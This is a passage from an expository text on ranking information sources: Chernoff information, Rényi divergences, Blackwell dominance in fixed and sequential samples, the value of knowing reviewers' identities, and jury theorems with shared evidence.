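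The later paper *Pride and Probability* examines how widespread the failures Belot identified are, using the same topological standard. It identifies several classes of problems in which a Bayesian converges to the truth on topologically typical sequences, and proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which she converges only on atypical ones.

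## A large crowd or a few experts

Each labeller in the previous section supplies a little evidence. A learner might instead buy labels from a pool of experts, who are almost never wrong but seldom answer. Either pool leads to complete learning if she buys enough labels. Which pool brings her close to the truth sooner depends on whether she has to fix the number of labels in advance.

*Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a learner guesses whether a statement is true or false. Both are equally likely, and she earns 1 for a correct guess. A label from the crowd pool is right with probability 0.75. A label from the expert pool is blank with probability 0.9, and otherwise is right with probability 0.999. Labels within each pool are conditionally independent. The learner either buys exactly 20 labels or decides after each one whether to buy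 another, as long as she averages no more than 20.

| Chance of a wrong guess | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 labels on average, free to stop | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

With exactly 20 labels, the main danger in the expert pool is that no expert answers. This happens with probability 0.9^20, or 12.2%, and the learner then has to toss a coin. These coin tosses account for nearly all of the 6.1% error rate. The crowd always gives her evidence, and she errs only if at least half of the 20 labels are wrong.

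If she can stop when she likes, her best rule is to keep buying labels until the odds reach a fixed level in favour of either answer. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with error rates as low uses fewer labels on average. In the crowd pool, she can afford to wait until one answer leads by 10 labels. The correct answer's lead grows by half a label per purchase on average, so this takes about 20 labels. The odds are then 59,049 to 1, so the chance of error is 0.0017%.

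In the expert pool, she can wait until one answer leads by two expert labels. Experts give one label in ten, so this also takes about 20 labels, and the odds that the leading answer is right are then 999², or nearly a million to one. Experts occasionally disagree, so the average is 20.04 labels, slightly over budget. To get back to 20, she has to stop at the first expert label about one time in 250, which raises her error rate from 0.0001% to 0.0005%.

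Free stopping helps so much because it moves labels from easy cases to hard ones. In 26% of cases, two experts have answered within the first ten labels, and the learner can save the rest of her budget. She uses the saved labels in the 39% of cases where fewer than two experts have answered after 20 labels, including the 8% where this is still true after 40.

This works only if the limit applies to the average across questions. Li and Liu suggest thinking of many similar questions that share one budget. A learner with a hard limit of 20 labels for a single statement can save money by stopping early, but she cannot reduce the expert pool's error below 6.1%.

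### Samples of fixed size

When the learner fixes the sample size in advance, her chance of error falls roughly exponentially with the number of labels. In 1952 the statistician Herman Chernoff found the rate, which now carries the name Chernoff information. For signal distributions P and Q in the two states, it is

C(P, Q) = −min ln Σ P(x)^s Q(x)^(1−s),

where the sum runs over all signals and the minimum is over s between 0 and 1. At s = 1/2 the sum is the Hellinger affinity from the previous section. Both pools treat true and false statements symmetrically, so for them the minimum is at s = 1/2.

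For the crowd, the affinity is 2√(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.866, and the Chernoff information is −ln 0.866 = 0.144. In the expert pool, blanks have probability 0.9 in both states, so they contribute 0.9 to the affinity. Expert labels add only 0.1 × 2√(0.999 × 0.001) = 0.006. The Chernoff information is therefore −ln 0.906 = 0.098.

Better experts would hardly change this. Even if they never erred, the affinity would be 0.9 and the Chernoff information 0.105. Li and Liu calculate that the crowd is more accurate in large fixed samples whenever experts answer less than about 13% of the time, however accurate those experts are. The crowd's advantage also grows with the sample. After 100 labels, its error is at most 0.3 in a million, while the expert pool's is at least 13 in a million.

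Chernoff studied tests of one hypothesis against another. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, extended the ranking to any decision with finitely many states and actions. They write ρ for e^(−C), which is 0.866 for the crowd and 0.906 for the expert pool. Consider the gap between the payoff of someone who knows the state and the payoff of someone with n signals. For large n, this gap is close to

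cρ^n/√n,

where the constant c depends on the source, the prior and the payoffs. The exponential term eventually outweighs any difference in c, so everyone comes to prefer the source with the smaller ρ. The number of signals needed for this can differ from one decision to another.

The value of one more signal is then about c(1 − ρ)ρ^n/√n, which falls as n grows. The first few signals may not follow this pattern. Suppose a learner who starts at even odds gains 1 by acting on a true statement and loses 9 by acting on a false one. She benefits from acting only if the odds that the statement is true are better than 9 to 1. Two crowd labels can raise the odds only to 9 to 1, so the first two are worth nothing and the third is worth something.

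Because the gap closes faster with a better source, each further signal from it is eventually worth less, and a buyer wants fewer of them. If each signal costs a small amount p, Moscarini and Smith show that the best number to buy is within one of

[ln p + ½ ln(ln p/ln ρ) − ln(c(1 − ρ))]/ln ρ.

At very low prices the first term matters most, so demand is roughly ln(1/p) divided by the Chernoff information. Halving the price raises demand by about five labels for the crowd and seven for the expert pool.

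The full formula excludes sources whose log-likelihood ratios lie on an evenly spaced grid, as they do in both pools. One reason is that some labels add nothing for a learner who only has to guess. In the crowd, the twentieth label is worthless to such a learner because at most it turns a lead of one into a tie. The exponential rates and the conclusion about demand still hold. If each label costs one millionth of the prize for a correct guess, a direct calculation gives a best fixed sample of 65 labels from the crowd or 104 from the expert pool.

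With more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the speed of learning. Moscarini and Smith prove that, in large samples, almost all the remaining loss comes from confusing these two states, whatever the prior and the payoffs.

### One sample size for every decision

A learner may have to choose a source before she knows what decision she will face. She would then like a single sample size beyond which one source is better for every decision. One source dominates another in large samples if n draws from the first Blackwell dominate n draws from the second for every sufficiently large n. Yaron Azrieli introduced this order in 2014, calling it "eventual sufficiency".

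In 1951, Blackwell asked whether repeated draws from two sources can be ranked even when single draws cannot. Moscarini and Smith wrote that they cannot, but Charles Stein in 1951, Erik Torgersen in 1970 and Azrieli all found examples where they can.

One of Azrieli's examples compares a laboratory that is right 90% of the time with a source that reveals the answer half the time and otherwise returns a blank. With a single draw from each, neither dominates, because the laboratory is better for simply guessing the answer and the revealing source is better when a mistake would be very harmful.

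After n draws, the revealing source has shown the answer unless every draw was blank, which has probability 1/2^n. To imitate n laboratory reports, its owner must be able to invent a list of reports when she has only blanks and doesn't know the state. She can do this exactly when the laboratory's two distributions over lists, one for each state, overlap by at least 1/2^n. The overlap is twice the laboratory's error in a plain guess, and 1/2^n is twice the revealing source's error, so the revealing source dominates whenever its error is no larger than the laboratory's.

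The revealing source dominates with six or eight draws but not with seven or nine, and it always dominates from ten draws onward. At ten draws, it errs 0.049% of the time and the laboratory errs 0.089% of the time. The result alternates because the laboratory's error stays the same when one report is added to an odd number of reports.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the general criterion for two states. It uses a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. The Rényi divergence of order t is

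R_t(P‖Q) = [1/(t − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^t Q(x)^(1−t)

for any positive t other than 1. As t approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as t grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio that any signal can have. Higher orders therefore give more weight to rare but strong evidence.

| Order t | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.288 | 0.197 |
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.549 | 0.689 |
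| 2 | 0.847 | 4.61 |
| Limit as t grows | 1.10 | 6.91 |

The Rényi divergence of several conditionally independent signals is the sum of their separate divergences. A hundred labels have 100 times the divergence of one label at every order, so the number of draws doesn't affect which source has the higher divergence. Mu and colleagues also show that a source that strictly dominates another must have a higher divergence at every order. The crowd has the higher divergence at order 1/2 and the expert pool has it at order 1, so neither dominates the other at any sample size.

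Their main theorem adds the converse for two states and sources with bounded likelihood ratios. It requires the pair of sources to be "generic", meaning that for each state, the strongest signals the two sources can give for it differ in strength. Under these conditions, P dominates Q in large samples exactly when P has the higher Rényi divergence at every positive order, both for the first state against the second and for the second against the first. Mu and colleagues construct a non-generic pair for which the theorem fails.

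The proof that the condition is necessary uses a decision problem for each order t. For example, when t is above 1, some decision problem gives a learner with posterior p a payoff of 2p^t(1 − p)^(1−t). At even prior odds, her average payoff from a source is e^((t−1)R_t), which increases with R_t. A source that is better for every decision must be better for this one, so its divergence of order t must be higher.

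The converse starts from the log-likelihood ratio L in favour of the true state, which for n draws is a sum of n independent terms. The average of e^(−L) in the true state is 1 for every source, so no source can shift the whole distribution of L upward. Mu and colleagues get around this by subtracting from L an independent exponential random variable with mean 1. They prove that one source Blackwell dominates another exactly when, for every threshold, this difference is at least as likely to exceed the threshold under the first source as under the second.

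In large samples, that comparison depends on how often the average evidence per draw is unusually strong or unusually weak. Large deviations theory gives the exponential rates at which these probabilities shrink, which can be calculated from the Rényi divergences. The source with higher divergences produces unusually strong evidence more often and unusually weak evidence less often. Because the sources are generic, a gap remains between their rates even for the most extreme evidence, so one sample size works for all thresholds.

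The criterion settled a conjecture by Azrieli. His laboratory and revealing source belong to a larger family of pairs, in which one source returns a blank half the time and the other never does. He conjectured that the source with blanks dominates in large samples whenever it has the higher Rényi divergence at order 1/2. Mu and colleagues proved this by showing that its divergence is then higher at every order. They also proved that, for a generic pair P and Q that cannot be ranked on one draw, P has the higher Rényi divergences if and only if there is some independent third source R such that P and R together dominate Q and R together.

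Sources that remain unranked can still be compared using samples of different sizes. The dominance ratio of P to Q is the least upper bound of the ratios m/n for which n draws from P dominate m draws from Q. Mu and colleagues show that this ratio equals the smallest value of R_t(P)/R_t(Q) over all orders t and both directions.

The smallest ratio for the expert pool relative to the crowd is 0.197/0.288 = 0.68, at order 1/2, and the smallest for the crowd relative to the expert pool is 1.10/6.91 = 0.16, in the limit of high orders. In large samples, an expert-pool label is therefore worth at least 0.68 crowd labels for any decision, but a buyer would need about 6.3 crowd labels to be sure of replacing it. The gap is wide because the expert pool does worst when silence is harmful and best when the learner needs extreme certainty.

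### Buying until the evidence is clear

Many buyers of information can decide how many samples to collect as they go. Li and Liu mention online platforms that extend an experiment on their users when early results are unclear, and developers of machine-learning models who buy more labels for an example when the first labels disagree. This approach is called sequential sampling, and it leads to a simpler ranking.

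The ranking has two definitions. F "large-budget dominates" G if there is some budget, meaning a limit on the average number of observations, above which F is at least as valuable as G in every decision problem. F "small-cost dominates" G if, in each decision problem, F is worth at least as much as G after subtracting the cost of sampling, whenever the cost per observation is small enough. If no two KL divergences in the comparison are tied, both definitions hold exactly when F has a larger KL divergence than G for every ordered pair of states.

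The KL divergence matters because, by Wald's identity, the average evidence when the learner stops equals the average evidence per label times the average number of labels. With 20 labels on average, the crowd's 0.549 nats per label give 11.0 nats and the expert pool's 0.689 give 13.8. When the evidence is inconclusive, the learner buys more labels, so Chernoff information no longer measures the error rate.

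A result that Chernoff published in 1959 shows why the divergence must be larger in every direction. Suppose there are two states i and j with prior probabilities μ_i and μ_j, each observation costs c, and the KL divergence of state i from state j is I_ij. Compared with someone who knows the state at no cost, a learner who samples optimally loses about

c ln(1/c) × (μ_i/I_ij + μ_j/I_ji)

when c is small. If she is almost sure at the start that the state is i, nearly all of her loss comes from the first term. A source with a smaller I_ij is then worse for her, however large its other divergences are.

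For example, the labellers in the previous section who call 90% of true statements and 50% of false ones true provide 0.37 nats per label about a true statement and 0.51 about a false one. Labellers who are right 72% of the time in both cases provide 0.42 nats either way, so neither group dominates the other. By Chernoff's formula, a learner needs fewer labels on average from the 72% group if their initial probability that the statement is true is above about 59%, and fewer from the other group if it is below that.

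Free stopping also reverses which source the learner should take more labels from. When a label costs one millionth of the prize, the best fixed sample is 65 labels from the crowd or 104 from the expert pool, but a learner who can stop freely should use an average of 24 from the crowd or 20 from the expert pool. Experts who answer less than 13% of the time always lose to the crowd in large fixed samples. With free stopping, they can win however rarely they answer if they are accurate enough, because an expert's KL divergence grows without limit as the expert's accuracy approaches 100%.

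The hardest part of Li and Liu's proof is to find a budget that works for all decision problems at once. They do this by showing how to reproduce, using F, the final report of any sampling plan that uses G. If the plan uses an average of T observations of G in state i, the reproduction uses on average at most

ρ_i T + A√T

observations of F. Here ρ_i is the largest ratio of G's KL divergence to F's, over all the alternatives to state i, and the constant A depends only on the two sources. If F has the larger divergences, every ρ_i is below 1, and for large budgets the saving outweighs the extra √T term. Reproducing the crowd's evidence from the expert pool takes about 80 expert-pool labels per 100 crowd labels, plus this overhead.

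The reproduction works by trial and error. It randomly draws a guess at the state and a report that the original plan might have produced, then samples F to test the guess. It releases the report once the evidence for the guessed state is as strong as the report itself would imply, plus a safety margin. If the evidence turns against the guess, it discards both and starts again. Li and Liu choose the probabilities of the guesses so that an attempt is equally likely to end in a release in every state. Failed attempts therefore reveal nothing about the state, and the released report has exactly the same probabilities as under the original plan.

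When the sample size is fixed, sources can be compared by a single number, the Chernoff information, if the threshold can differ between decisions. If one threshold must hold for all decisions, the comparison depends on the whole family of Rényi divergences instead. When the decision maker can choose when to stop sampling, requiring one threshold for all decisions doesn't change the comparison, except in ties.

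### Three or more states

The Rényi criterion for fixed samples applies to two states. Mu and colleagues conjectured a version for more, and Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples*, proved a slightly different one for sources with finitely many signals. Their measures compare all d states at once:

D_α = [1/(max α_k − 1)] ln Σ p_1(x)^α_1 × … × p_d(x)^α_d,

where p_k(x) is the probability of signal x in state k and the exponents add up to 1. Either all the exponents lie between 0 and 1, or one is above 1 and the rest are zero or negative. With two states these are the Rényi divergences.

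The theorem also uses two kinds of limit. One gives the KL divergence for each ordered pair of states. The other, reached by letting the exponents grow, is the logarithm of the largest value over all signals of

p_1(x)^β_1 × … × p_d(x)^β_d,

where the exponents add up to zero and exactly one is positive. With exponents of 1 and −1 for two states and 0 for the others, this is the largest likelihood ratio between the two. If P is strictly ahead of Q on all of these measures, P dominates Q in large samples. If n draws from P dominate n draws from Q for even one n, then P is ahead or level on all of them.

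The conjecture had weaker conditions. In the last group of measures, it required P to be strictly ahead only when the exponents compare two states, and allowed ties when they involve three or more. Farooq and colleagues didn't know whether any pair of sources met these weaker conditions but not their own. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, found such a pair and proved the conjecture false.

| State | P: signal 1 | P: signal 2 | Q: signal 1 | Q: signal 2 |
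|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

P satisfies every condition of the conjecture, but n draws from P do not dominate n draws from Q for any n. The two results are consistent because this pair has a tie that the theorem's assumptions exclude. The tie occurs with exponents of 1 for state 0 and −1/2 for each of the other states, which give the ratio of a signal's probability in state 0 to the geometric mean of its probabilities in states 1 and 2. For both of P's signals, this ratio is 0.5/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 5/4. For Q, it is 0.5/√(3/5 × 4/15) = 5/4 for the second signal and lower for the first, so P and Q have the same largest ratio.

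Because of this tie, P does not dominate Q at any sample size. After n draws, every list of signals from P has a ratio of (5/4)^n, and so does the list from Q that repeats the second signal n times. To imitate that list, a garbling of P would have to blend some of P's lists. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a blend has a ratio below (5/4)^n unless all the lists in it favour state 1 over state 2 by the same factor. To match Q's list, that factor would have to be (9/4)^n. But the factor for every list from P is a power of 4, and (9/4)^n never is.

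P is still the better source in other respects. Its KL divergence is larger than Q's for all six ordered pairs of states. Li and Liu's theorem then implies that a learner who can choose when to stop sampling will do at least as well with P in every decision problem once her budget is large enough. But if the sample size is fixed in advance, then for every sample size there is some decision problem in which Q is better.

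*Multivariate Majorization of Continuous Statistical Experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the theorem of Farooq and colleagues to signals that can take a continuous range of values, such as measurements. It also generalises the dominance ratio to any finite number of states. If no two states have the same signal distribution under P, the best rate at which draws from P can replace draws from Q is the smallest ratio of P's divergence to Q's over all permitted exponents.

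### Mutual information and the Blackwell order

Ranking sources by one number would be simpler. The usual candidate is mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces the Shannon entropy of the learner's beliefs. Garbling a source never increases its mutual information, so a source that Blackwell dominates another has at least as much mutual information.

The converse fails. At even odds, a crowd label carries 0.19 bits of mutual information and an expert-pool label carries 0.10. A learner who used this measure to decide which labels to buy would choose the crowd, even though the expert pool is better when she can stop freely. The measure also depends on the prior. If she initially gives the statement only a 0.1% probability, an expert-pool label carries about a fifth more mutual information than a crowd label.

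Even a source with more mutual information at every prior can be worse for some decisions. In the first section's example, source A is right 75% of the time, and source B reveals the answer 30% of the time and otherwise returns a blank. B removes 30% of the learner's entropy on average, whatever her prior. A removes 19% at even odds and a smaller share at any other prior. B therefore has more mutual information at every prior, but A is better for someone who has to guess at even odds.

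Mutual information measures how much a source is worth to someone whose payoff is the logarithmic score for stated probabilities. Varying the payoffs covers all decisions even if the prior stays fixed, as Perez-Richet's proof of Blackwell's theorem showed, but varying the prior with only the logarithmic payoff does not.

Mutual information is also a poor guide to large samples because it isn't additive over independent signals. For a yes-or-no question, it can never exceed one bit, however many labels the learner buys. Additive measures avoid this problem. Mu and colleagues prove that, with two states, any such measure must be a weighted combination of Rényi divergences if it never rises under garbling and is finite when likelihood ratios are bounded. The choice of weights determines whether the crowd or the expert pool ranks as more informative.

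Johannes Rauh and co-authors found a more surprising conflict in *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017). They coarse-grained a source's inputs, merging some of the states before the source responds to them. In their example, the original source has at least as much mutual information as the coarse-grained one at every prior, but the coarse-grained one is more useful for a certain decision.

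A simpler case shows how merging states can help. Suppose a source always reports "yes" in states 1 and 3 and "no" in state 2. It is useless to someone who knows that the state is either 1 or 3. Now suppose that whenever the state is 1 or 2, a coin toss decides which of the two the source responds to. In state 1 it then reports "no" half the time, while in state 3 it still always reports "yes", so she can infer from a "no" that the state is 1. Here the merged source also has more mutual information than the original for her prior. In the example of Rauh and co-authors, it does not have more at any prior, so comparing mutual information would not reveal that the merged source could be the better one.

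## Reviews whose authors are hidden

Readers of product reviews often can't tell which reviewers are informed, whereas a buyer of labels from the expert pool could tell an expert's answer from a blank. People who know nothing about a product rate it too, and a website may show only the overall score. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a product is good or bad, and each reviewer either recommends it or advises against it. She sees either the reviews with names attached or only the number of favourable ones.

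Immorlica and colleagues built a model to measure how much a learner gains from knowing who wrote each review. Each review comes from a new reviewer, drawn at random from a distribution that the learner knows and that does not depend on whether the product is good. Reviewers differ in their experiments, meaning the probabilities with which they praise good and bad products. A source-aware learner sees each review together with the experiment that produced it, while a source-blind learner sees only the review. Knowing the reviewer therefore helps only in judging how far to trust the review. Immorlica and colleagues give raw reviews as an example of source-aware learning, and aggregate ratings and summaries written by language models as examples of source-blind learning.

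Because each review has a different author, the reviews are conditionally independent even for the blind learner. They would not be if a single reviewer of unknown quality had written them all.

### Why variety helps only the learner who sees names

The blind learner can treat every review as coming from one average reviewer, whose table of probabilities is the average of all the reviewers' tables. Suppose a third of reviewers always tell the truth, a third praise everything and a third criticise everything. A good product then gets a favourable review two-thirds of the time and a bad product one-third of the time. If both learners start at even odds, one review moves the blind learner's probability that the product is good to 2/3 or 1/3. The aware learner becomes certain if the review is from a truthful reviewer, and otherwise stays at 1/2.

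The aware learner can always ignore the names, so her experiment Blackwell dominates the blind learner's. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that when the reviewers become more varied around the same average (a mean-preserving spread), the aware learner's new experiment dominates her old one. The blind learner's experiment does not change. This holds for any finite number of states and signals.

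Suppose we replace a reviewer who is right 75% of the time with either a perfect reviewer or one who guesses, chosen by a coin toss. A learner who doesn't know which of the two wrote the review is in the same position as before, because the review is still right 75% of the time. A learner who does know can do at least as well, and usually better.

Three crowds with an average accuracy of 75% show the effect. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the learner has to guess which.

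| Crowd | Error, 3 unnamed reviews | Error, 3 named reviews | Unnamed reviews per named review, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right 75% of the time | 15.6% | 15.6% | 1 |
| Half right 60%, half right 90% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 1.6 |
| Half always right, half guessing | 15.6% | 6.3% | 4.8 |

The last column is the ratio of the Chernoff informations. With only one review, the learner's error is 25% for all three crowds whether or not she sees the name, because she follows the review either way. Names start to help when reviews conflict and she has to decide which to believe.

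### Finding one honest reviewer in twenty

The gap is much larger when good reviewers are rare. Suppose 5% of reviewers always report the truth and the rest toss coins. The aware learner knows the answer as soon as she finds one truthful reviewer. The chance that she has found none after n named reviews is 0.95^n. If she has found none, she has to guess, and she is wrong half the time. Her chance of error is 0.95^n/2, which is 1.01% after 76 reviews and 0.96% after 77.

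An unnamed rating is right with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, so the blind learner's best guess is the majority view. After n ratings, correct ratings outnumber wrong ones by 0.05n on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9987√n. Under the normal approximation, the majority is wrong 1% of the time when this average margin is 2.326 standard deviations. To reach that error rate, she needs (2.326 × 0.9987/0.05)² ratings, or about 2,160, which is 28 times as many as the aware learner needs.

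| Share of truthful reviewers | Named reviews for 1% error | Unnamed ratings for 1% error | Ratio | Ratio as the target error tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | about 130 | 7 | 11 |
| 5% | 77 | about 2,160 | 28 | 41 |
| 1% | 390 | about 54,000 | 139 | 201 |

If the share of truthful reviewers is ε, the aware learner needs on the order of 1/ε reviews, because she only has to find one truthful reviewer. The blind learner needs the average lead after n reviews, εn, to exceed chance fluctuations of about √n. That takes on the order of 1/ε² reviews, which is more by a factor on the order of 1/ε.

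### The bound and its proof

In their main theorem, which covers two states and two signals, Immorlica and colleagues prove that crowds like these are the worst case for a blind learner. Let x be the probability that the average reviewer criticises a bad product, and y the probability that they praise a good one. The average reviewer's distance from being uninformative is ε = x + y − 1, which is the difference between a good product's chance of a favourable review and a bad product's.

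The theorem assumes "no fake data", meaning that this difference is at least zero for every reviewer, so a favourable review is never evidence against the product. Despite its name, the assumption allows a paid reviewer who praises everything, because those reviews are uninformative.

Under this assumption, the dominance ratio of named to unnamed reviews, which is the number of unnamed reviews that each named one can replace for every decision in large samples, is at most

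2 ln(1 − ε)/ln(1 − ε²),

which is close to 2/ε when ε is small. The formula gives 4.8 for an average accuracy of 75% and 101 for 51%. The paper itself quotes 8 and 200 for these two cases, which do not follow from its formula.

The proof first finds the crowd in which knowing the reviewers' names helps most. Any reviewer who meets the assumption has the same table of probabilities as exactly one lottery over people who always tell the truth, people who praise everything and people who criticise everything, because these three types are the corners of a triangle containing all permitted reviewers. Replacing each reviewer with their lottery spreads out the crowd without changing its average. This makes the aware learner better informed and doesn't affect the blind learner, so the dominance ratio cannot fall. In the resulting crowd, a share ε of reviewers are truthful and the rest are useless.

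The dominance ratio is the smallest ratio of the two experiments' Rényi divergences, so the ratio at any one order is an upper bound on it. Immorlica and colleagues use order 1/2, where the divergence is −2 times the logarithm of the Hellinger affinity. Truthful reviewers contribute nothing to the affinity because they never say the same thing in both states, so a named review has an affinity of 1 − ε. An unnamed review has an affinity of √(1 − ε²) if the average reviewer is equally accurate about good and bad products. Dividing the named review's divergence by the unnamed review's gives the bound. If the average reviewer is more accurate about one kind of product than the other, the unnamed review's affinity is lower for the same ε, and so is the bound.

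For the crowd with 5% truthful reviewers, order 1/2 gives the lowest upper bound of any order, so its bound of 41 is the exact dominance ratio. The ratio of unnamed to named reviews needed approaches 41 slowly as the allowed error shrinks. It is 28 at an error of 1% and 35 at an error of one in a million, which takes 256 named reviews or about 9,000 unnamed ones.

### When extra ratings make up for missing names

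Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a blind learner with on the order of 1/ε times as much data is at least as well informed, in Blackwell's sense, as an aware learner. The theorem limits how many unnamed reviews a set of named ones can dominate. It doesn't establish their conclusion, which requires unnamed reviews to dominate named ones. Mu and colleagues point out that the two comparisons generally give different ratios.

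In the 5% crowd, no number of unnamed ratings dominates even one named review. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1,000 from a bad one, and starts at even odds. One named review is worth 0.025 to her, because it has a 2.5% chance of proving that the product is good. An unnamed favourable rating multiplies the odds by 0.525/0.475, or 1.105, so she would not buy until favourable ratings outnumbered unfavourable ones by 70. The first 69 ratings are therefore worth nothing to her. For any number of unnamed ratings, a large enough possible loss would make them all worthless, while the named review would keep its value.

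Extra ratings do make up for missing names if the decision is fixed before the number of ratings is chosen. The result of Moscarini and Smith implies that, for any decision with finitely many actions, the blind learner's loss relative to someone who knows the state shrinks at an exponential rate at least as fast as that of (1 − ε²)^(m/2) after m ratings. The aware learner's loss cannot shrink faster than (1 − ε)^n after n reviews. Any multiple above the bound is therefore enough in large samples, but the buyer who could lose 1,000 needs more ratings before this holds than someone who only has to guess.

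### Recognising good reviewers without names

Researchers studying paid online labelling had already found a gap of the same order. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) considered a crowd where a share q of workers, the "hammers", are always right and the rest, the "spammers", answer at random. A learner who knows who the hammers are errs with probability (1 − q)^n/2 after n labels, as in the example above. She needs on the order of 1/q labels, while a majority vote needs on the order of 1/q².

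The paper's own method doesn't require knowing which workers are hammers, only which labels came from the same worker. It alternates between giving more weight to workers whose answers agree with its current estimates on other tasks and re-estimating the answers with those weights. If each worker does at least 1 + 1/q tasks and there are enough tasks overall, the number of labels needed per task is again of order 1/q. Giving each reviewer a consistent pseudonym could therefore preserve much of the value of names.

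However, the guarantee has a large constant. When 5% of workers are hammers and the target error is 1%, it requires about 3,400 labels per task, more than the 2,160 required for a simple majority vote. The method can do better in practice. When Karger and colleagues asked 28 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make 50 colour comparisons, the method began to outperform majority voting at about eight labels per comparison. In simulations, it had no advantage over majority voting when workers did too few tasks to reveal who was reliable.

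Dai, Jin and colleagues, in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, applied a related idea to restaurant reviews on Yelp. Their adjusted average accounts for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy, and they found that even a simple algorithm can make the rating much more informative. They also allow for reviewers influenced by earlier reviews and for restaurants whose quality changes, both of which the model of Immorlica and colleagues leaves out.

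### Reviewers who invert the truth

If some reviewers report the opposite of the truth, having more reviews cannot always make up for not knowing who wrote them. Suppose half of all reviewers always tell the truth and half always invert it. Good and bad products then both receive favourable reviews half the time, so a learner who cannot tell which type of reviewer wrote each review stays at her prior after any number of them. A learner who knows the reviewer's type needs only one review, because she can reverse it if it came from an inverter.

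The same problem can occur when the ratings are informative on average. If 52.5% of reviewers tell the truth and 47.5% invert it, unnamed ratings are right 52.5% of the time, as in the 5% crowd. The blind learner again needs about 2,160 ratings for an error of 1%, but the aware learner needs one review instead of 77. That review makes her certain, so it dominates any number of unnamed ratings and the dominance ratio is infinite. So no bound that depends only on ε can hold without the "no fake data" assumption or something like it.

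A blind learner who knows that every reviewer is an inverter can reverse the ratings. Karger and colleagues do not assume the learner knows the distribution of workers, so they have to assume the average worker is right more than half the time. Without that assumption, the learner could not distinguish truthful workers labelling one set of items from inverters labelling a set whose true answers are the opposite.

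### More than two ratings or states

Many websites use five stars instead of two ratings, and the proof fails with as few as three. Suppose that good and bad products both receive one, two or three stars with equal probability. The crowd might consist of three equally common types, each of whom gives every product the same number of stars, so knowing the reviewers' names doesn't help. But an equal mixture of reviewers following each of the nine rules that assign one rating to good products and one to bad products would produce the same average. Six of these rules give different ratings to good and bad products, so a single named review reveals the state two-thirds of the time. The average no longer determines which crowd is the worst case. There is also no obvious version of "no fake data", because it is unclear which state two stars should indicate.

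Immorlica and colleagues based their proof on a formula for the dominance ratio, which they lack for more than two states. They suggest using the large-sample theorem of Farooq and colleagues, but it assumes that every signal is possible in every state, whereas a truthful reviewer's report rules some states out. In *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions*, Verhagen, Tomamichel and Haapasalo (2024) removed this assumption for two broad classes of experiments. They found that the relevant divergences depend heavily on which signals rule out which states, so a bound for more than two states may have to treat different kinds of truthful reviewer separately.

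## Juries that vote at once, share evidence or vote in turn

Unlike the reviewers in the previous section, members of a jury or an expert panel rarely judge independently of one another. They have heard the same witnesses, learned from the same textbooks, or seen how their colleagues voted. An extra juror therefore tells a learner less than an extra reviewer would, and sometimes adds no information.

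Condorcet analysed the simplest case in 1785, a jury whose members vote independently on whether a defendant is guilty. Each juror is right with the same probability, which is above 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his result that as a jury with an odd number of members grows, a correct majority becomes more likely, and its probability tends to 1. If each juror is right with probability 0.6, a jury of 11 reaches the correct verdict 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. A jury of 1,001 errs less than once in ten billion trials.

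The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes tends to 0.6. Adding two jurors makes a correct verdict more likely. They can change the verdict only if the others were split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. When this happens, they correct a wrong verdict more often than they overturn a correct one, in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

The verdict is a garbling of the votes, so a learner who sees the full count knows more. Starting from even odds, a 51 to 50 split gives the majority's answer odds of only 1.5 to 1, while a 61 to 40 split gives it odds of about 5,000 to 1. Someone who hears only the verdict gives it odds of a little under 50 to 1 in both cases.

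A majority vote can also be less accurate than the jury's best member. If one juror is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. A learner who knows these accuracies would follow the best juror even when both others disagree, because their combined likelihood ratio of 2.25 is smaller than the best juror's 9.

### Jurors who share the same evidence

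Jurors in a courtroom all hear the same testimony, and most legal systems forbid them to use anything else they know, so an extra juror brings no extra evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. Every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion from the hair, and adding jurors does not protect against this mistake.

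In Dietrich and List's model, the state affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of the state. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets any body of evidence as well as possible. The evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Each juror agrees with the ideal observer with probability above 1/2.

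Suppose the evidence is misleading 20% of the time, and each juror agrees with the ideal observer 70% of the time. A juror is then right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it misleads, or 62% of the time overall.

| Jurors | Correct majority, independent jurors who are right 62% of the time | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 75.3% |
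| 101 | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

As the jury grows, the majority almost always agrees with the ideal observer, who is right 80% of the time. Dietrich and List prove that the majority's accuracy tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, however skilled the jurors are and even if some bodies of evidence are harder to interpret than others.

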